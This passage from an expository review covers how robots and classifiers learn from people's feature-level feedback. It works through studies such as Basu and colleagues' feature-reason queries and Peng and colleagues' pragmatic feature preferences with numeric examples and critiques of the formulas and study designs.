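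People can also run out of useful words to label. In a simulation with news articles, raising the number of labeled words from 10 to 100 made the classifier worse, because the simulated labeler had to accept words like "south" as signs of a company acquisition. The real users seemed to notice when they were running out, since they spent most of the first three minutes on words and then moved on to documents.

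Settles also compared his method with generalized expectation, using ten words per category. On baseball against hockey, his method reached 96.9% and generalized expectation 49.9%, no better than guessing. That result is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.92 that Druck and colleagues' method had scored on the same two sports with about 11 words in total. The choice of words or the implementation may explain the gap. Settles found that generalized expectation was often more accurate with more than 30 words, but too slow for an interactive program.

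In all three studies, labeling a word was three to five times faster than labeling a document. But the studies had 16 participants in total, and every task involved words that people already knew how to read.

### Features that tell two examples apart

A person may find it easier to say why a zebra isn't a horse than to say which features matter in general. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that uses such explanations. For example, the learner predicts that an animal is a horse and shows an earlier horse as its reason. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing. If the animal is a zebra, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that distinguishes it from that horse, such as stripes.

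*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) states the underlying assumption that the examples fall into $m$ groups, each with a single label, and that for any two groups with different labels, some feature is present in every member of one and absent from every member of the other. Under that assumption, the number of mistakes is at most of order $m^2$, however many features exist.

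A simple learner shows why. It keeps one rule per group, such as "animals like this one are horses". When a zebra triggers that rule and the teacher answers "stripes", the learner adds "unless it has stripes", so no zebra triggers the rule again. Each rule needs at most $m-1$ such conditions, one for each other group. The learner starts a new rule only when an animal fits none of the existing ones, which happens at most $m$ times. It therefore makes at most $m(m-1) + m = m^2$ mistakes. For three groups, the limit is nine, regardless of how many features the teacher can choose from.

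One wrong answer breaks the argument, because a teacher who says "stripes" about an unstriped animal may lead the learner to exclude the wrong group for good. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows the teacher to behave arbitrarily on up to $k$ examples and gives an algorithm whose mistakes are of order $m^2k + mk^2$. Leaving out constants, a learner with ten groups ($m = 10$) makes up to 100 mistakes with a perfect teacher and up to 2,000 with a teacher who gives ten bad answers. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) provides the first systematic theory of the protocol in a general framework. It also proves a lower bound on the learner's mistakes by constructing an adversary that breaks the rules at most $k$ times.

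A NIPS 2018 reviewer objected that the original method seems to leave all the work of building the model to the user. This is partly fair, since the teacher must know features that hold without exception across whole groups, but she only has to name one feature at a time, and only after the classifier makes a mistake. The same reviewer considered the experiments merely illustrative, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proofs.

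### Correcting the model's reasons

A system can also show a person which features it is using and let her cross out the wrong ones. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez turn those crossings-out into a penalty. For each example $n$ and input $d$, set $A_{nd} = 1$ if the input should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2$$

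where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The derivative measures how much the predictions would change if the input changed slightly. A model that depends on a crossed-out input therefore pays for it, even when its predictions are right.

The same penalty would break the tie between the laptop and the bowl. For a linear reward, the derivative with respect to the bowl's distance is the bowl's weight. If the owner crosses out the bowl, the penalty per example at λ = 1 is 0 for the tied weights (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5), so training selects the laptop without any new comparisons.

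Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, get a similar effect by adding data. Their learner presents a prediction together with an explanation of it. Suppose it has classified a hockey post correctly because of the writer's email signature. The person marks the signature as irrelevant, and the system makes copies of the post with other signatures and the same label. This works with any kind of classifier, including those without usable derivatives, as long as the system can alter the irrelevant part and leave the rest intact. (Later methods do the same with irrelevant regions of an image.)

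Both corrections depend on the person noticing the mistake, and they address only features that should not matter. They would have done little to help the feeding robot that Tien and colleagues trained, because it misused an input that does matter.

### Robots that ask about features

Unlike words, most features of a robot's motion don't have names that people already know. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) studied features without familiar names in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, in which a robot asks for labels, for demonstrations, or about features. For a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks if it was right. For a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to take over. For a feature query, it might ask whether the height of pouring matters.

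In an initial study of how people learn, twelve participants watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks and asked the experimenter roughly 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% were requests for a label and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Most questions could be answered with yes or no. In 59% of the feature questions, participants also pointed or moved something, for example trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered.

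In the main experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a two-armed humanoid robot. After two demonstrations of a skill, Simon asked two questions about it. At the end, participants ranked the three kinds of question.

| | Label queries (pouring cereal) | Demonstration queries (adding salt) | Feature queries (pouring soda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked smartest | 3 of 18 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked most informative | 4 | 8 | 6 |
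| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Time for the robot to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Time for the person to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Feature queries were also the ones that people misunderstood. Five participants had trouble with at least one, and the experimenter had to repeat the question. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute this partly to language, since none of the five was a native English speaker. Excluding these cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average, close to the time needed to give a label.

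Participants who understood the question could not always answer it. Fifteen of the 18 gave a plain yes or no, but one participant explained that the answer to the question about pouring heights depended on the situation. Recording "yes" in a case like this would teach the robot something false.

The study can't show which kind of question teaches a robot most. Each kind was used with only one skill, so a preference for feature queries may partly be a preference for pouring soda. The researchers also wrote the questions in advance, and Simon did not learn from the answers. The most widely applicable result is probably the practical advice that a robot should demonstrate the feature it is asking about. By demonstrating, Simon could ask about keeping "this orientation" without mentioning angles or axes.

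### From categories to rewards

Much of this transfers to reward learning. People can pick out relevant features before they have seen much data, which leaves the learner fewer features to consider. It is less certain that feature queries save time. The robot Simon and its teachers took about 17 seconds to ask and answer either a feature query or a label query, whereas for text, labeling features was much faster than labeling documents.

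A classifier's tolerance for rough weights doesn't transfer. A classifier only has to assign each document to the right class, and the words in a hockey post are mostly evidence for the same class. It therefore makes little difference whether "puck" counts for twice or half as much as "goal", which is why a flat 90% or a flat 50 imaginary occurrences worked.

A reward must specify the trade-off between features that a person wants at the same time. The two owners from earlier have weights (1, 2) and (4, 1) for uprightness and distance from the laptop. If asked to label the features, both owners would say that each feature matters and that more of it is better. But the first owner prefers trajectory B and the second prefers A, because A scores higher whenever uprightness has more than 2.5 times the weight of distance. If the robot gave each labeled feature a default weight of 1, it would choose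 B for both owners and tip the second owner's coffee.

In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (Gopalakrishnan and Soni, 2020), a user scores an item such as an advertisement and names the features she liked or disliked, without saying how much each one counted. The named features enter a linear model, and regression on the scores estimates their weights. In the paper's tests, only about 20 of 200 features mattered to the user, so the feature answers could make the regression much easier. But the users were simulated, and the experiments compared ways of choosing items with the feature answers always available, so they don't show how much those answers helped. Basu and colleagues instead ask people which feature was most responsible for a particular choice, which gives some information about the relative weights.

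## Asking which feature decided a choice

After the owner of the coffee robot picks trajectory B, the robot can ask her why. Basu and colleagues built a reward-learning method around that question and tested it on simulated cars.

### A choice and a reason

A passenger watches two short trajectories that start from the same situation. She says which one she prefers, and then picks the feature most responsible for her preference from a list of the features in the reward. The robot holds a belief $b(\theta)$, which is a probability for every candidate set of weights. It multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give these two answers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

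$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(c \mid \theta)\, P(f \mid \theta)$$

Here $c$ is the trajectory she chose and $f$ is the feature she named. The first answer follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a rationality coefficient $\beta_c$. For the second, write $\Delta_i$ for the difference between the two trajectories' totals on feature $i$. Basu and colleagues then use

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta_f\, \theta_f\, |\Delta_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta_f\, \theta_i\, |\Delta_i|)}$$

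with a separate coefficient $\beta_f$ for how reliably people name the right feature.

A feature's contribution to the choice is its weight times the difference between the two trajectories in that feature, so the passenger's answer describes this pair of trajectories and not her priorities in general. Suppose distance from other cars has a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2. If the trajectories differ by 0.1 in distance and by 1 in speed, distance contributes 0.08 and speed contributes 0.2. She will probably name speed, even though she gives distance four times the weight.

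Now suppose the robot considers only two possible passengers, equally likely: a cautious one with weights (0.8, 0.2) for distance and speed, and a hurried one with weights (0.2, 0.8). It shows two trajectories, and the passenger prefers the one that is better by 1 on both features. Both passengers would score that trajectory higher by exactly 1, so her choice leaves the belief at 50:50. Then she names distance. At $\beta_f = 2.5$, the cautious passenger gives that answer with probability

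$$\frac{e^{2.5 \times 0.8}}{e^{2.5 \times 0.8} + e^{2.5 \times 0.2}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82$$

and the hurried one with probability 0.18. The belief moves to 82:18.

### Features that people dislike

The printed formula is flawed because it takes the absolute value of the difference but keeps the sign of the weight, so a feature that someone strongly dislikes becomes an unlikely answer.

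One of the seven features in the driving experiments grows as the car gets closer to the edge of the road. A passenger who hates being near the edge would have a negative weight on that feature, say −0.8, along with 0.2 for speed. If two trajectories differ by 1 on both features, the formula gives her an 8% chance of naming the road edge, even though it plainly decided her choice. If the programmer had measured distance *from* the edge instead, her weight would be +0.8 and the chance 82%, but her answer can't depend on which way the programmer defined the feature.

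The simplest repair is to take the absolute value of the whole product, $|\theta_f \Delta_f|$. Basu and colleagues do this themselves when they estimate $\beta_f$ from data, so the other version may be a slip. With this repair, the feature answer is evidence only about the size of a weight, and the comparison has to supply the sign. (Gopalakrishnan and Soni avoid the difficulty by having the user mark each feature as liked or disliked.)

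A second repair uses the feature's signed contribution toward the trajectory that the person chose, which is her weight on the feature times how much higher the chosen trajectory scores on it. Under this model, she is unlikely to name a feature that counted against her choice. Basu and colleagues mention a model of this kind as an alternative but don't adopt it. They treat her choice of trajectory and her choice of feature as independent once the weights are known, and call this a design choice. Someone can therefore make a mistake in the comparison and still name the right feature.

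The two repairs can lead to different beliefs. Suppose trajectory B scores 1 higher on distance from other cars and 1 lower on speed. The passenger picks B, which at $\beta_c = 2.5$ moves the belief to 82:18 in favor of the cautious passenger. She then names distance as the deciding feature. With the first repair and independent answers, her answer is new evidence as strong as her choice, and the belief moves to 95:5. With the second repair, distance contributes 0.8 and speed −0.2 for the cautious passenger, against 0.2 and −0.8 for the hurried one. The gap is 1 in both cases, so either passenger would name distance 92% of the time after choosing B, and the belief stays at 82:18.

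The second result seems more sensible here. B was better on only one feature, so anyone who chose B had only one reason to give. If people are explaining the choice they just made, the independent model counts the same reason twice and makes the robot overconfident. The feature answer is most useful when several features favored the chosen trajectory.

### Choosing the next pair

A robot that can ask only 20 or 40 questions needs to choose informative ones. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) have the robot choose the comparison that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. Basu and colleagues extend this rule to comparisons that also ask which feature decided the choice.

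The volume is the total probability before rescaling. It starts at 1, and an answer $a$ shrinks it to $P(a)$, the probability that the robot gave to that answer after averaging over its belief. The answer therefore removes $1 - P(a)$. Since the robot doesn't know which answer it will get, it picks the pair with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,[1 - P(a)] = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2$$

For the combined question, $a$ covers every pairing of a trajectory with a feature, so seven features give 14 possible answers.

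This score is high whenever the answer is hard to predict, whatever the reason. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that, for comparisons, a pair of identical trajectories gets the best possible score. The person has to guess, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. The same happens with the combined question, because identical trajectories also make every feature an equally likely answer.

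Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead:

$$I = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[H(a \mid \theta)]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, which reflects her own indecision. Subtracting it favors questions that the robot can't answer but the person can.

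Here are both scores for three pairs. They were calculated assuming that the cautious and the hurried passenger are equally likely, both coefficients are 2.5, the answers are independent, and the first repair is applied.

| Pair of trajectories | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.75 | 0 |
| B farther from other cars but slower | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| B farther from other cars and faster | 0.57 | 0.31 |

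Volume removal ranks the useless pair first.

According to Bıyık and colleagues, the rule still worked in earlier studies because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a decent one before finding the worthless optimum. Basu and colleagues chose from a fixed pool of 7,000 questions, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations, which limited how bad a question could be. But the rule tends to produce hard questions even when it avoids identical pairs. For example, if a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and considers speeds from 0 to 10 meters per second, volume removal may have it ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

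Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, and 12 watched a physical robot. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found that learning was faster with information gain, with fewer wrong answers early on. Builders who use feature questions today should probably keep asking them but replace the rule that selects them.

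### What the experiments found

Basu and colleagues first used simulated people. The reward had seven features: closeness to the center of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not driving backward. For each of 20 true rewards, the robot asked up to 40 questions, either comparisons alone or comparisons with a feature question.

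When the simulated people answered perfectly, the combined questions did better on all four measures. The robot assigned more probability to the true weights and to weights close to them, its best guess was closer to the truth, and the car lost less reward when it drove by that guess. The evidence was strongest for the probability of the true weights and weakest for the closeness of the best guess (p = 0.02).

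The ranking was the same on all four measures when the answers were noisy. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the simulated people also answered comparisons with different reliability under the two methods, in line with a pilot study. If their answers were more reliable under the combined method, as the pilot would suggest, then part of that method's advantage came from an assumption in the simulation.

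A robot also has to assume how reliable people's reasons are. Basu and colleagues set this reliability, $\beta_f$, to 2.5, although their pilot data suggested 3.8. They then varied the true value while keeping the comparisons free of errors. When people named features at random, the robot performed about as well as it did with comparisons alone, and at the upper end of the range it matched its performance with perfect answers. Overestimating reliability therefore did little harm in this setup. It could do more harm when the comparisons also contain errors, or when people's reasons are wrong in a consistent direction.

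In a user study, ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year of driving experience, answered 20 questions of each type. For each student, the robot learned one reward from each type of question. The students compared the best trajectory under each reward in ten new traffic situations and chose the trajectory from the combined-question reward 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it matched what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in the car.

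This is decent evidence that the extra question improves the learned reward, but the study matched the methods on number of questions, not answering time. Twenty combined questions require up to 40 answers, so a fairer test would have given the comparison method more pairs. The feature question might still do better, because a choice among seven features can provide up to 2.8 bits of information and a comparison at most 1. However, real answers provide less than the maximum, and the study did not record the time per answer.

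The students didn't mind the extra work. On average, they rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the trajectories.

### Did naming a reason make people more consistent?

The pilot seemed to support that last rating. It found a β of 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them. For a pair whose rewards differ by 0.8, that means choosing the better trajectory 99% of the time instead of 78%.

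The pilot can't establish that having to give a reason made people choose more carefully, because the two methods showed people different pairs. Basu and colleagues note that their algorithm picked pairs with small overall differences, concentrated in very few features. Two trajectories that differ only in speed are easier to compare than two that differ in every feature.

The size of the reward gap between trajectories may also matter, because β measures consistency relative to that gap. Someone who picks the better trajectory 78% of the time gets a β of 1.6 if the gap is 0.8, but about 5.6 if the gap is 0.23. So people could make as many mistakes under one method as the other and still appear three times as consistent under one. Showing the same pairs to everyone, with half the participants giving reasons, would settle the question.

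### The puzzle about "I don't know"

Sometimes no single feature decides a choice. Basu and colleagues therefore let people skip the feature question, and the robot then learns only from the comparison.

They simulated a person who skips when nothing stands out. With seven features, random answering would name each one 14.3% of the time. The simulated person skipped if her probability of naming each feature was within 6.6 percentage points of that, a threshold the team took from another pilot. After 40 questions, the robot's belief looked like this:

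| | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of weights close to them |
|---|---|---|
| The person must always name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| The person may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| The person may skip, and the robot predicts skips when it chooses questions | 0.003 | 0.23 |

(The paper gives the 0.8 as 0.9 in another passage.)

Allowing people to skip questions helped because it removed answers that were close to random. When the robot also predicted the skips, it did about as badly as if it had never asked about features, even though avoiding questions that the person won't answer should have helped further.

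Basu and colleagues were surprised, and suspected that volume removal interacts badly with the model of skipping. The formula suggests how this could happen. If the person skips naming a feature, the question has only two possible answers and can remove at most half the volume, while a question she answers fully can remove up to 13/14. A robot that predicts skips will therefore avoid the pairs she would skip. Among the rest, it still prefers the pairs with the least predictable answers, and some of those lie just beyond the threshold, where she names a feature almost at random. The robot may therefore select the bad questions that skipping doesn't filter out. A robot that ignores skips wastes some questions, but the skips keep the worst answers out of its data.

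That explanation is untested, and the result is an average over 100 runs with a single true reward. Repeating the experiment with information gain would be a good test, since under that rule the person's own indecision doesn't raise a question's score.

Basu and colleagues discard skipped questions, but a skip is also evidence. If a passenger can't say whether distance or speed decided her choice, the two probably contributed about equally. Bıyık and colleagues use this kind of evidence for comparisons by adding an "About Equal" button. In their model, the chance that a person presses it falls gradually as the difference in reward between the trajectories grows. At their standard setting, the chance is 46% when two trajectories are equally good and 10% when their rewards differ by 3. Learning from these answers instead of discarding them improved performance in three of four simulated tasks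 and made little difference in the fourth. There is no obvious obstacle to treating skipped feature questions in a similar way.

### Where the question stops working

The method needs features that people can understand from a short description. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out most features a neural network learns from raw data. The list of features also has to be short. Seven items are manageable, but 50 would take longer to read than the trajectories take to watch. If the true reason isn't on the list, the passenger has to skip the question or name something close to it.

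The method also assumes that people know why they chose as they did, which we can test only by comparing their stated reasons with their choices. The sample of ten students is small, and it favors the method because the students already drive. They have words for speed and lane position, and probably opinions about both. An owner watching a seven-jointed robot arm may not have words for the features of its motion or opinions about them.

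No one seems to have independently replicated the study. The first author's next method, described in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019), keeps volume removal but drops the feature question, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier result. It has people make two comparisons in a row, each continuing the same drive, to learn how a passenger's preferences change when another car cuts in.

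### Later ways of asking why

Later work mostly keeps the idea and changes how people give the reason. (The term "feature query" is not consistent across this literature. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it means asking a person to set the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed.)

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let people tick several reasons for a choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", which suits choices that no single feature decided. A neural network learns to predict both the preferred trajectory and the ticked reasons, so the reasons influence what its inner layers represent. But unlike in Basu and colleagues' method, they don't directly constrain a weight. With 350 labeled pairs, a simulated off-road robot reached its goal without a collision 77.5% of the time,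 compared with 67.5% when it learned from the task reward alone. That gain reflects the preferences and the reasons together, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added.

In *PREDILECT* (2024), people explain in their own words why they preferred a video, instead of choosing a feature from a menu, and a language model maps the explanation to features such as speed or distance from a person. They can leave the text box blank if they are unsure. In two simulated tasks, the method learned faster with 200 questions than ordinary comparisons did with 400. People can also skip the choice and comment on a single trajectory in comparative terms. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten users spent 20 rounds on each method, and their average ratings were 23.9% higher for the language-based one. When people write freely, though, the robot depends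 on the language model to interpret them correctly.

Merker and colleagues reverse the order. Their robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on it *before* she compares the trajectories. In a study with 12 participants and ten comparisons per task, this improved the learned reward, made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. In simulations where the robot was unsure about only one feature and kept directing attention to it, performance rose at first and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. If the robot asks for the reason afterward instead, the person can weigh every feature, but she may base her choice on one the robot is already sure about.

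Except for the language-based ones, these methods record a preference for the whole trajectory and, at most, an indication of what mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask the person which features of an example are preferable. The robot then learns the direction of her preference for each feature she mentions, and the method can also draw conclusions from the features she leaves out.

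## Learning from the features people mention and leave out

The owner of the coffee robot might say that she picked trajectory B because it stayed away from the laptop, without mentioning the tilt of the cup. Peng and colleagues learn from that omission too, by assuming that the features a person leaves out had no effect on her choice.

### Comparing one feature at a time

After the owner chooses between two options, the robot asks her which is better on uprightness alone and which is better on distance from the laptop alone. With weights of (1, 2), she prefers B overall and on distance, but A on uprightness. A robot that has all three answers won't conclude from her choice of B that she likes her coffee tilted.

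Each feature $j$ gets its own reward function $r_j$, and the total reward of an option $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(x) = \sum_j \theta_j \, r_j(x_j)$$

The answer about a single feature follows the Bradley–Terry model, with $r_j$ in place of the total reward. Training then minimizes a mixture of two losses:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\, L_{whole} + \gamma \sum_j L_j$$

The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the model gave 60% to the owner's overall choice, 70% to her answer on uprightness and 50% to her answer on distance. The losses are then 0.51, 0.36 and 0.69. With γ at 0.5, the value that worked best for Peng and colleagues, the total is 0.78.

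The feature answers train only the functions $r_j$, so they teach the robot which direction is better on each feature. The robot still has to learn the trade-offs $\theta_j$ from choices between whole options, because owners with weights (1, 2) and (4, 1) would give the same feature answers.

The method also needs a reward that splits into separate features. Peng and colleagues give an example of a preference that doesn't split this way, in which someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size in themselves. Their feature comparisons also don't allow ties, so a person who doesn't care how tall a mushroom is must still prefer one height.

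### New training pairs from silence

Peng and colleagues also ask the person which features were important for her choice. If she compares two mushrooms and doesn't mention their weight, the method assumes she would make the same choice if the weights were swapped. It therefore swaps them, copies her answer to the new pair and adds that pair to the training data. It does this for every combination of unmentioned features.

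If the options differ on $k$ unmentioned features, there are $2^k$ combinations, one of which is the original pair. For mushrooms with six features, an answer that mentions one feature yields 31 extra pairs if the two mushrooms differ on the other five. An answer that mentions three yields seven if they differ on the other three. Randomly drawn mushrooms will agree on some features, so with three equally likely values per feature, an answer that mentions one feature yields about 12 extra pairs on average.

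Teso and Kersting's copies of a hockey post with different email signatures work in much the same way, but in their example the person had explicitly marked the signature as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask which features are irrelevant, partly because the list could be long and partly because they considered the question redundant, though it is redundant only if people mention every relevant feature.

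The 31 pairs are also less informative than 31 real answers. Write $c_j$ for the amount that feature $j$ contributes to the chosen option's lead, so that swapping the feature turns $c_j$ into $-c_j$. The copied labels are all correct only if

$$\sum_{mentioned} c_j > \sum_{unmentioned} |c_j|$$

Together, the new pairs imply that the mentioned features would have decided the preference even if all the other features had favored the other option. This is a much stronger claim than the answer to a single-feature query, which implies only that the named feature mattered more than each of the others individually.

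### When the copied label is false

Suppose a person's true weights on three features are 2, 1.5 and 1. She prefers an option with values (1, 1, 1) to one with (0, 0, 0) and mentions only the first feature, which contributed the most to her preference.

| Features swapped | Chosen option | Other option | True rewards | Copied label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 4.5 and 0 | Correct |
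| Second | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 and 1.5 | Correct |
| Third | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 and 1 | Correct |
| Second and third | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 2.5 | False |

In the last row, the training data mark an option she would reject as the one she prefers. The more features a person leaves out, the more easily this happens. For example, a mentioned feature that contributes 2 is more than four times as important as an unmentioned feature that contributes 0.45, but five such unmentioned features outweigh it because together they contribute 2.25.

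Peng and colleagues considered two ways of making new pairs. One gives the unmentioned features any possible values, which assumes that they never matter to this person. The other only exchanges the values in the pair she saw, and they chose it because it was more cautious. It prevents some large errors. If someone picks a JetBlue flight at \$210 over another airline's flight at \$200 and mentions only the airline, exchanging the prices is harmless, while inventing a JetBlue flight at \$900 may not be. But it doesn't prevent the error in the table above, where every value comes from the original pair. Exchanging those values turns two features that supported her choice into two that oppose it.

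Swapping one feature at a time would have avoided the false label here, though not in every case. If the third feature had counted against her choice from the start, contributing −1, swapping the second feature alone would have left a total of 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5.

Swaps can also bias the learned weights when their labels are correct. Suppose the mentioned feature contributes 2 and one unmentioned feature contributes 1.5. A model with the true contributions gives the original answer a probability of 97% and the swapped one 62%, for a total loss of 0.50. A model that ignores the unmentioned feature gives both 88%, for a total loss of 0.25. The swaps therefore pull the weight of every unmentioned feature toward zero, and the robot needs other comparisons to counteract this. If the coffee owner keeps talking about the laptop, her robot may learn to ignore the tilt of the cup.

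### How much silence reveals

The method takes its idea from pragmatics, the study of what people communicate beyond the literal meaning of their words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give the example of Alice, who says that she ate some of the cookies. Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because then she would have said "all". A pragmatic learner applies the same reasoning to an utterance $u$ about a reward:

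$$P(\theta \mid u) \propto P(u \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The conclusion to draw from an omission depends on $P(u \mid \theta)$, the model of what people with given weights would say. Suppose each feature has a 50% chance of mattering to the owner, and she never mentions one that doesn't. If she mentions 70% of the features that matter, an unmentioned feature still has a 23% chance of mattering. If she mentions only 20%, the chance is 44%. The swapping rule treats this chance as zero in both cases.

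An earlier rule was even harsher on unmentioned features. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), people taught a simulated robot by chat message which colored shapes to collect. After each message, the pragmatic learner lowered its reward estimate for every feature the teacher didn't mention. It also treated a message that said only "pink circles" as praise for pink circles. With live teachers, it earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for a literal learner and 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. The two rules were always used together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the rule about unmentioned features.

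What people leave out also depends on their goal. In the 2022 study, 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms and sent 2,772 messages. When a tourist would visit only the patch on the screen, guides mostly told them to pick a particular mushroom. When the tourist would go on to unknown patches, guides mostly described the value of a feature, such as being spotted. A learner that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned an average reward of 0.94 on future choices, compared with 0.79 for one that took messages literally. But that gain came mainly from the instructions, so looking beyond the literal meaning of descriptions added little.

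Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, treat unmentioned features very differently. They had pairs of people play a flight-booking game in which one player knew a set of preferences and told the other which flight to book. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" probably cares about JetBlue, but she may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal. Their model therefore learns from both the words and the flight they pick out. If that flight arrives latest, the model assigns a higher probability to her liking late arrivals, even though she never mentioned the time.

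On new sets of three flights, this model found the user's favorite 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when learning from the words alone and 52.8% when learning from the chosen flights alone. Words were most useful early in the game. Later, people tended to repeat the features they felt most strongly about, while each new flight provided evidence about all eight features. This is a problem for the swapping rule because it suggests that people leave out features with moderate weights as well as irrelevant ones.

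Assuming that people are teaching when they aren't is also more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a person who walks on the pavement while a robot tries to learn whether grass is allowed. If grass were allowed, someone who is just walking would still choose the pavement half the time, so a literal robot that starts at 50:50 should end up 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching would be completely sure, because a teacher would have stepped on the grass to show that it was allowed. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that expects teaching, paired with a person who isn't teaching, never does better than a literal robot paired with a person who is. In demonstrations from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference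 wasn't significant. This evidence concerns demonstrations, but a robot could similarly read too much into a feature that a person doesn't mention.

### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tested their method with simulated people who answered perfectly. The mushrooms had six features (texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The reward depended on one, three or all six features. They compared four kinds of training data: choices alone, choices with feature comparisons, choices with swaps, and choices with both.

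The full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, and choices alone needed the most. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of extra pairs. Peng and colleagues report that both additions helped even when all six features mattered. It is puzzling that the swaps helped in that case, since a perfect description of such a reward leaves no features to swap (unless some of the randomly drawn weights were zero).

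This test couldn't reveal the problem of false labels because the simulated people mentioned exactly the features that affected the reward, so every swap was correct. The comparison also counted pairs of mushrooms instead of answers, even though a full set of feature questions adds six answers to each pair.

The flight-booking task is a better test of learning from the features people leave out, because it used descriptions that real people had written for Lin and colleagues' game. Peng and colleagues sampled 20 reward functions over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. GPT-4 marked which features each description mentioned. The full method again learned faster than learning from choices alone.

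That result is encouraging, because many of the omitted features must have mattered. Lin and colleagues drew each weight at random from five values, only one of which was zero, so on average fewer than two of the eight features were irrelevant. Yet one user wrote only about the longest stop and the number of stops. The swaps probably helped anyway because ignoring a moderate weight does little harm when the robot has seen only a few comparisons. The false labels should do more harm as comparisons accumulate, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

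### What the questions cost people

In the user study, 36 people recruited online judged mushrooms, with 12 in each of three groups. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared every feature, and the third also described the important features. Everyone answered 30 queries. The rewards learned from their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulation.

The people who compared every feature took longer than those who only made choices (p = 0.03), found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01). The people who gave descriptions showed no significant difference on any of these measures. This is surprising at first because Peng and colleagues define the third kind of query as the feature comparisons plus a description, but presumably these participants compared only the features they had mentioned.

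"No significant difference" is weak evidence with groups this small. A test with 12 people per group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, so a moderate negative effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

A more serious limitation is that the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. Peng and colleagues gave them the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The participants could see which features had zero weight, so they had an unusually good basis for leaving those out. Someone judging real mushrooms would have to work out what mattered to her and then remember to mention all of it.

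### Later tests

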